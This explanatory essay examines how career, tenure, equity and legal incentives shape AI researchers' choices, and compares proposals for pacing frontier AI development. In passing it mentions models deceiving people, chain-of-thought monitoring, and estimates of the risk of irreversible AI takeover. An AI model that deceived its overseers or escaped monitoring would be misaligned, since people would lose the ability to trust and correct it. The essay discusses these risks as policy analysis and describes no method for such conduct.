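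Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. This waste is tolerable because a poor protein structure does little harm before someone improves it. A published method for removing a model's safeguards can do harm immediately, and nobody can take it back.

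Scientists may also rush more than they need to. In another paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein measured how much scientists lose by coming second. According to a summary by iSchools, an association of information schools, projects that came second were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal. That loss is far smaller than in the simple race above, where whoever comes second loses everything. The 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated both the chance of losing a race to publish and how much they would lose.

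Academics usually publish much more as their tenure decision approaches, and their publication rate peaks just before it. Afterwards, output stays high in laboratory sciences such as biology but drops substantially in fields such as mathematics and sociology. Academics with tenure also take on more novel and risky work, and write fewer highly cited papers. So an assistant professor who puts off a four-year safety project until she has tenure would be behaving much as other academics do. But tenure seems to encourage originality in general, and an original idea in AI could just as well make models more capable as make them safer.

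Longer funding has a similar effect. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with similarly accomplished biologists funded by the National Institutes of Health. The institute tolerated early failure, while the NIH reviewed its grants more often, set targets in advance and was unforgiving of failure at renewal. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored newer lines of research. The comparison allowed for differences in the scientists' earlier records, but the institute may have chosen people whose promise those records didn't show.

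### What AI researchers write about

There is some evidence of what AI researchers present as the merits of their work. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main AI conferences, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that, in their 2021 preprint, they found performance more often than any other value, in 87 per cent of the papers.

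Many papers also praised a method for generalising well. Birhane notes in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), that this usually meant only that the method performed well on other data. Authors almost never discussed whether the method would serve society's wider needs.

These papers all predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They also show what authors thought would impress reviewers, which may differ from what the authors cared about. Still, what reviewers reward matters, because once researchers compete on performance in influential papers, later researchers must do the same to get their work noticed.

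*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) builds on this work and could help show whether the field has changed. Its list of ten common values, drawn from a reading of 100 abstracts, includes performance, novelty, efficiency, ethics and effects on society. The list has no separate category for keeping systems under human control, so a count based on it might miss a shift from work on fairness to work on control.

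In 2020 NeurIPS tried to make authors think about harm by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The next year the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. The 2020 requirement made thousands of researchers write at least a few sentences about consequences, but it probably changed few projects, because they wrote the statement after finishing the work. A frank account of serious dangers was also unlikely to help a paper get accepted.

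Safety makes up a small share of AI research, but how small depends on what counts as safety. Including fairness, privacy and protection against faulty inputs gives a much larger share than counting only work on controlling systems more capable than people. Lack of interest is one limit on the share. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rank 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, names a shortage of people with the right technical skills as another. It also warns that funders and newcomers may follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out less fashionable work that would do more good.

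### What AI researchers think

When asked directly, many AI researchers express more concern than their papers suggest. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed them since 2016 and published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 responses from December 2024. On average, respondents put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18 per cent. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier.

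About half of them therefore gave a risk above roughly 7 per cent, the level above which, in the earlier calculation, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses. The comparison is rough because they were judging all future AI and included outcomes in which people lose power but survive.

Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. Wording might affect estimates of the risk of extinction too.

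Researchers can believe that AI is risky without wanting to slow it down. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers broadly agreed that safety research should have a higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

More recent evidence on whether researchers want to slow AI development is weak. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and that nearly 40 per cent wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even if the sample were random, it is small enough that either figure could easily be off by nine or ten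 percentage points. The survey also came only weeks after OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model, so some of the concern may have been a reaction to that news.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have held both views, which are consistent because one can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it. This helps to explain why concern and caution don't always go together. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

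Many academics who build AI think it will do good, so it is too simple to say that they know it is dangerous and build it anyway for the sake of their careers. In the Cybernews survey, 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while 29 per cent expected it to be bad. A professor working on a model for finding drugs may welcome the citations, but she might do the same work without them.

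Careers can also shape what researchers believe. Someone who has spent ten years making models more capable has good reason to hope that they are safe, and people who thought otherwise may have left the field or never joined it. In the 2025 survey, safety researchers strongly disagreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, while the other groups of experts leaned slightly towards agreeing. Safety researchers may know more about the danger, or they may have chosen the job because they already believed in it. The survey can't separate these explanations or show whether capability researchers are well informed or biased.

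### When the rewards favour caution

Tenure can also make caution easier. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the 2023 call for a pause, were senior professors and could do so without risking their jobs. Company researchers, whose pay and shares may depend on the next model, are much less free to call for a pause. But tenure equally protects professors who think the danger is imaginary, and researchers get it only after they have formed their habits and chosen their specialities.

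Safety research has also become a good career. Governments and foundations pay for it, leading companies recruit people who do it, and studies such as the one on automated alignment researchers get worldwide attention. Choosing safety is a much smaller professional risk for a student now than it was in 2015.

This popularity could make safety researchers rush to publish too. The biologists Hill and Stein studied rushed most on the proteins that everyone agreed were important. If a hundred groups compete to stop models from deceiving people, each has a reason to publish before checking whether its method works on a new model or only hides the deception. A false result could do more harm here than in most fields, because a company might rely on it when deciding whether a system is safe enough to release.

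Researchers are most likely to race each other when they agree on which problems matter and can see how to make progress on them. This is true of safety problems with good tests, but not of the search for failures nobody has thought of. A young researcher looking for the next paper would be wise to choose a problem with a test. The work that most needs time, such as the search for unknown failures, is therefore unlikely to be rushed by competition, but it may not get done at all.

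### Changing the rewards

One way to slow a publication race is to give some credit to the team that comes second. A few biology journals already accept papers from teams that another group has just beaten. Suppose again that a researcher is in the simple race against a rival who needs six months on average, and that she also discounts future rewards by about 10 per cent a year. Her best time to publish is after 0.4 years if the loser gets nothing, but after about 2.2 years if the second paper earns half the credit. She would then almost certainly come second, but her paper would be thorough. In safety research, a careful second paper would also be an independent check on the first.

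Committees could also give credit for work they now tend to ignore, such as showing that a published safety method fails. If they counted safety papers the way they count other papers, researchers would write more of them, but probably short ones on easy problems. Asking candidates to submit only their three best pieces of work would make this less tempting, though committee members would have to read the work instead of counting papers.

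It is harder to give researchers credit for results they withhold. A trusted body could keep dated, confidential records of dangerous AI findings, much as Gregory Breit did for fission papers, and confirm to a tenure committee that a candidate had made such a finding. It would need experts to check each claim, or researchers could get credit for findings that were false or harmless. Its records would also be a target for theft because they would describe dangerous methods.

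Longer grants are easier to introduce, and the evidence from biology is encouraging. A grant of seven or ten years would make a four-year safety project much less daunting for a researcher with tenure. It would help an assistant professor less, unless the university also allowed more time before its tenure decision. Because long grants encourage original work of all kinds, a funder that wants more safety research would have to ask for it specifically.

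Review before publication could stop a dangerous paper, but it is harder to enforce now than when Breit had to persuade only a few journals. An AI researcher can put a paper and its code online in an afternoon. Reviewers might also struggle to judge the danger, since a method for finding flaws in a model's safeguards can help people attack the safeguards as well as repair them.

Review works better before a project starts, when the plan is easy to change and the researcher still needs the money. Stanford has tried this by making some AI grants conditional on an ethics review of the proposal. Funders could ask applicants how they will test for misuse and what results would lead them not to publish. That would reach academics who need grants, but companies train most frontier models with their own money. AI Impacts' researchers note that these companies also publish less and less at the venues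 where academics compete.

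## How do pay, shares and job security affect what company researchers do?

Few company researchers have the job security of a tenured professor. An American employer can usually dismiss staff at any time without giving a reason. A foreign researcher who is dismissed while on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country. AI companies also pay researchers partly in shares, which researchers have to stay at the company to collect.

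### What a researcher loses by leaving

Shares *vest* when an employee gains the right to keep them. They typically vest gradually over four years, and someone who leaves very early gets none of them.

Suppose a company grants a new researcher shares worth $4 million, vesting evenly over four years. After two years, half the shares have vested and the share price has tripled, making the whole grant worth $12 million. She now thinks the company is moving too fast.

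| What she does | Value if the price holds | Value if a delay cuts the price by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays for two more years | $12 million | $9.6 million |
| Leaves and keeps her vested shares | $6 million | $4.8 million |
| Leaves, criticises the company and forfeits her vested shares | 0 | 0 |

Leaving costs her $6 million in shares. If she goes to a competitor, a new grant may make up for much of that, so changing companies costs her less than leaving the industry. If she stays, the delay she wants would cost her $2.4 million. Even after leaving, she would lose $1.2 million if the company slowed down. The last row applies only if the company can take back vested shares, which OpenAI threatened to do in its exit documents until 2024.

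According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026), holders of Anthropic's share options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The unvested $46 billion averages almost $9 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. But early recruits have far more than recent ones, because they can buy shares for less than a dollar each.

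These figures show how large the incentive is, but not whether it changes what anyone does. The best evidence comes from other industries. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found that fewer employees left after a company gave options to most of its staff, but departures rose again about three years later. The options seemed to postpone resignations more than prevent them. If AI researchers behave the same way, some who want to leave over safety will wait, perhaps through the years when leaving would have made the most difference.

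A researcher who thinks AI could kill her also has a selfish reason to slow it down, but a weak one. Suppose her resignation would lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million. If she values her own life at $10 million, that is worth $10 to her, far less than the $6 million she would give up. But it would save 8,000 lives on average. So a researcher who resigns over safety does so almost entirely for other people's benefit.

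### Promotion, computing power and colleagues

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into their companies' products. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics while their colleagues were focused on launching products. Their companies rewarded measurable results, which ethical work rarely produces, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on. They took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

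The interviews describe how people experienced the work, but they don't measure how often companies ignored good warnings. Most of the interviewees also weren't trying to control frontier models. Still, a safety researcher seeking promotion has a similar difficulty, because a colleague can point to a model's higher test scores, while she may only be able to say that a disaster didn't happen.

A safety researcher also needs the company's computers. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been struggling to get enough computing power. Leaving can reduce a researcher's access further, because few outsiders can study unreleased models. She may therefore stay to do safety work, and keep quiet so that the people who allocate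 computing power continue to give her some.

Loyalty to colleagues may also discourage researchers from resigning, though its effect is harder to measure. A researcher who resigns leaves her friends with more work, and if she explains why she left, they may feel accused. But the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued that when one person or laboratory stops work, others find it easier to stop too.

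### The revolt at OpenAI in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week, and most of the directors left.

The employees had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But they may have signed for other reasons too. The board had hardly explained its decision, many employees liked Altman, and some feared the company would collapse. Once most of their colleagues had signed, anyone who refused would also have stood out.

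More than nine in ten employees signed, so many recent recruits must have signed too, even though they had no vested shares to sell. This is some evidence that the share sale wasn't the only reason employees signed, although the recruits would also have wanted their unvested shares to keep their value.

The revolt suggests that employees who act together can overturn a board's decision. It is weaker evidence that they chose speed over safety, though it is often described that way. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

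### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

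Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company removed the threat and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had included similar promises. It said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

The exit agreements clearly gave people a reason to keep quiet. Nobody can say how many would otherwise have spoken, because outsiders can't tell who was silenced and who had nothing to say. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that the threat didn't work on him, but not whether it worked on others.

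In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous.

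### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Two years later, many more employees were willing to sign a letter about AI's dangers. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people from leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

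*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, points out that the signatories did not ask for development to slow down immediately. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) lists a report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but as individuals.

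Critics complained that the signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. This is a little unfair, because one engineer can't negotiate with China. But signing required little sacrifice, since nobody had to give up shares and the signatories at OpenAI and Anthropic were agreeing with their employers. The letter is therefore much better evidence of the signatories' beliefs than of what they would give up for them. Drake Thomas, a signatory who works at Anthropic, estimated a roughly 40 per cent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, though he called the figure very approximate.

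Even so, some signatories were nervous about being named. A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They may have feared their managers, but they could equally have feared strangers online.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there for four months. According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he left with none. Other researchers had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but they had worked for years and presumably kept their shares.

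Coxon made his warning more believable by leaving two months early. He pointed out that he no longer gained from raising Anthropic's value, so his talk of extinction was hard to dismiss as advertising. He still has shares in OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic, and might profit if Anthropic lost business to it. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wants the whole industry to slow down, which seems unlikely to make OpenAI's shares more valuable.

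In his resignation post, reproduced in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he gave reasons other than money for his colleagues' decision to stay. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners.

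Shares could still influence researchers, since a person with $10 million at stake may find it easier to believe that her company is the responsible one. Nobody can test this by studying resignations alone. Coxon's case shows that someone can ignore the incentive, but the people who stay because of it are still at the company, along with others who stay because they sincerely think it is right.

Some employees criticise their companies without leaving. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates some open disagreement. But a senior researcher with rare skills risks less than most by speaking out, and a new recruit on a work visa might not want to do the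 same.

### Recruits who want a careful employer

Companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom care about safety. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that recruits told competitors why they had turned them down. His story suggests that competing for these researchers makes companies more careful, but he benefits if people believe it.

Coxon's career partly supports it. He left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Leike also went to Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI, so a careless company can lose good people. But Coxon worked on pretraining at both companies, so Anthropic's reputation for caution also helped it recruit someone who made its models more capable.

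Anthropic says it tries to hire people who care about the public benefit. HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant’s Worst Enemy* reports that Amodei has called this "painful in the short run", because the company turns down otherwise qualified candidates. Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* reports that the company also asks candidates what they would do if its shares became worthless. Candidates can easily guess the right answer to that question. Turning down skilled people is more convincing evidence that the company hires this way, but outsiders can't check how often it happens.

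A company can lose the reputation that attracts recruits. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. If students believe this, Anthropic may have to do more for safety or pay more to recruit them.

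Wealth can also make people braver. Once a researcher's shares have vested and she has sold enough to live on, she can afford to resign or risk being dismissed. Anthropic's share sale will give hundreds of people that freedom, which some may use.

### Legal protection for people who report danger

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report something illegal. The signatories of the 2024 letter said this wasn't enough, because much of what worried them about AI was legal.

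California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

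The protection for catastrophic risks covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor, or a pretraining engineer who comes across a dangerous result by chance, may not qualify. A general fear that the industry is moving too fast, like Coxon's, would probably not count as a specific danger. The law also doesn't give employees a right to go to the press.

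Proving retaliation is also difficult. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said one reason was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security, while OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal and accused him of leaking information. SB 53 makes such cases easier for employees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. But the law does nothing for someone who resigns, so the researcher in the example would still lose her $6 million.

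### Does Anthropic's stock market listing change the incentive to delay?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the opening ceremony, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems for as long as necessary to be confident they are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

Outside shareholders can't easily force him to hurry. The seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good as well as shareholders' interests. The sale also brought in money that would help the company survive a delay. HeadTopics puts Anthropic's cash at about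 $200 billion, though the company has also promised suppliers more than $900 billion over the next 19 years.

A greater danger may come from inside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warns that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over holding back a model. This is plausible, since OpenAI's employees revolted against its board in 2023.

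According to thezvi, employees get special votes on these decisions, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Pledging shares does not remove the conflict of interest, because someone who plans to give $10 million to malaria research still has a good reason to want the shares to rise.

The listing also lets employees see every day what a decision does to their wealth, and it sets dates on which they can sell. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027. After that, most employees must schedule their sales in advance, many at least 60 days ahead, which makes it harder to profit from inside news. An employee who started with $10 million in shares can sell $3.5 million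 soon after the results. A 20 per cent fall in the price just before then would cost her $700,000 on those shares alone.

Such dates seem to matter at other companies. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that growth in research and other investment tended to fall in periods when more of a chief executive's shares were about to vest. Chief executives who can soon sell shares seem to put less into work that pays off later. Amodei's stake was worth nearly $20 billion at the listing price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Losing a fifth of his stake might make little difference to him, but a loss of the same proportion would matter to a junior engineer hoping to buy a house.

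OpenAI has postponed its own listing, and Altman argued that going public now would be unwise, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026). Staying private doesn't remove the financial pressure, since OpenAI's employees were already waiting in 2023 to sell shares.

It is too early to know whether the listing has changed any decision at Anthropic. Amodei announced the delay to pretraining 11 days after the shares began trading, but the October prospectus had already told investors about it, so the delay isn't evidence of how Anthropic behaves as a listed company. In January, as its employees' next chance to sell shares approaches, Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. If it waits longer and the share price falls, that will be strong evidence that it can still put safety first. If it begins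 on time, outsiders will need to see its internal assessment to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company gave in to financial pressure.

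## Which rules for delay have been proposed, and what could go wrong?

In January Anthropic will decide for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. OpenAI has left itself similar freedom. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the company's safety framework has since 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A law, a treaty or a shared promise would take some of these decisions away from individual companies.

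Four proposals are detailed enough to compare. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published five principles for American legislation. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on capability for every frontier developer. Lifland and the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development, then negotiate with China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty that could halt progress for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.

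| Proposal | What triggers the delay | Who decides | How others check | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A much more capable model, or safeguards that lag behind capability | A government agency | Licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies | After 60 to 90 days unless the agency extends it, or when safeguards catch up |
| OpenAI | A model reaches an agreed capability threshold | Developers jointly, and eventually "society" | Published scores, with no inspector named | When developers show that their safeguards are sufficient |
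| Lifland | A government order, as soon as possible | The United States, then also China | Auditors inside companies, later special hardware | With an international deal, or if talks fail |
| Scher and colleagues | The treaty takes effect | A council led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews and spies | When alignment research has a long record of success |

### Amodei's five principles

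Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with at least these elements:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before selling it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test and audit frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
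3. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The government could stop companies from training or using models above a given level of capability if safety and security had not improved to match.

The waiting period is the most original of these. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next.

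Mynavi News reports that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company could obey the law and still be liable for harm it caused by carelessness. thezvi agrees with both points but worries that companies could satisfy the rules on risk reports and audits without becoming safer. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for complying with California's law and a separate one that it treats as its real policy.

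Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which is much weaker than Amodei's principles. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws. A model that was merely too hard to monitor would probably not count as an imminent threat, so the bill could not enforce Amodei's fifth principle. A rival bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

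### What a waiting period would do

Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days, or about three a year. If it has to wait *w* days before each new model can help to build the next, and can do nothing useful in the meantime, a generation takes 120 + *w* days. The number of generations per year falls by

*w*/(120 + *w*).

A 14-day wait, the length Anthropic is trying out, would therefore cut the number by about 10 per cent. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, would cut it by about 38 per cent.

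During the wait, the company could still prepare data, install computers, run safety tests and continue research with older models. If half of the wait overlapped with work it had to do anyway, a 75-day rule would add only 37.5 days to each generation.

| Wait | Cut if a generation takes 120 days | Cut if a generation takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, no overlap | 10% | 19% |
| 14 days, half overlapping | 6% | 10% |
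| 75 days, no overlap | 38% | 56% |
| 75 days, half overlapping | 24% | 38% |

The last column shows the rule's main attraction. If AI doubled the speed of research, a wait of fixed length would slow companies down proportionally more. People who expect no such acceleration can support the rule because they expect it never to slow companies down much.

Fewer generations don't necessarily mean less progress, since a company could make each one a bigger step. It could also split a large improvement into many small ones, none "significantly" more capable than the last. An agency would have to measure improvement from a fixed earlier model to prevent this.

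### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI wants its limits to depend on how capable a model is, so it needs a measure that developers can share. It favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one *token* at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the tokens that actually appear the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

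log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. For example, suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so it was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki published scores on OpenAI's own internal code. The perplexities below assume that he used natural logarithms.

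| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities he describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

These differences look tiny compared with the differences in what the models can do. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He sees this as a reason to watch the score, because developers may not be testing for the abilities that appear next. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can do something specific, such as monitor models with a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

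He also acknowledges four weaknesses. The hardest to overcome is that perplexity reflects pretraining and doesn't capture later improvements, including chain-of-thought reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would hardly have slowed the company during those years, even though its models became much more capable.

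Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring the loss per character would fix this, but companies also train on different data and use different test passages. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the problem of comparing scores, and that Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

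Another weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure any task people care about. Some text is also impossible to predict, so the score has a lower limit that nobody knows, and equal falls in the score could represent very different gains. On OpenAI's code, a fall in log-perplexity from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error if the limit is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3.

Perplexity is still useful as an early warning, and OpenAI gave away commercially sensitive information by publishing its scores. But the proposal is much less complete as a rule for delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. In 2023, OpenAI suggested a limit on how fast capability could grow each year and an international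 authority to inspect developers. Altman calls the new proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit.

### Pausing first, negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing the early pause that Lifland wants by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The phone assistant described earlier would still answer its owner's email, and the company would still earn money, but the company would have no computing power left to train a better model. It would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data made by other companies' AI.

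The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies might later have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Eventually, the government might instead limit the risk each company creates, with outside assessors estimating the chance that a company's work would cause an irreversible AI takeover.

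To illustrate such a limit, the group supposes that full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk of takeover, and that the United States could cut this to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. Three companies would then each be allowed a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month, for a combined risk of 40 per cent in about 17 months. The group calls this limit "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose the figure to reflect what the United States might manage alone, which is why it would much prefer an international deal.

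Its preferred deal, Plan A, would pause frontier development for a couple of years while countries built a safer system. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it depends on world leaders setting aside politics and greed.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit the total computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring, and people could keep using existing models.

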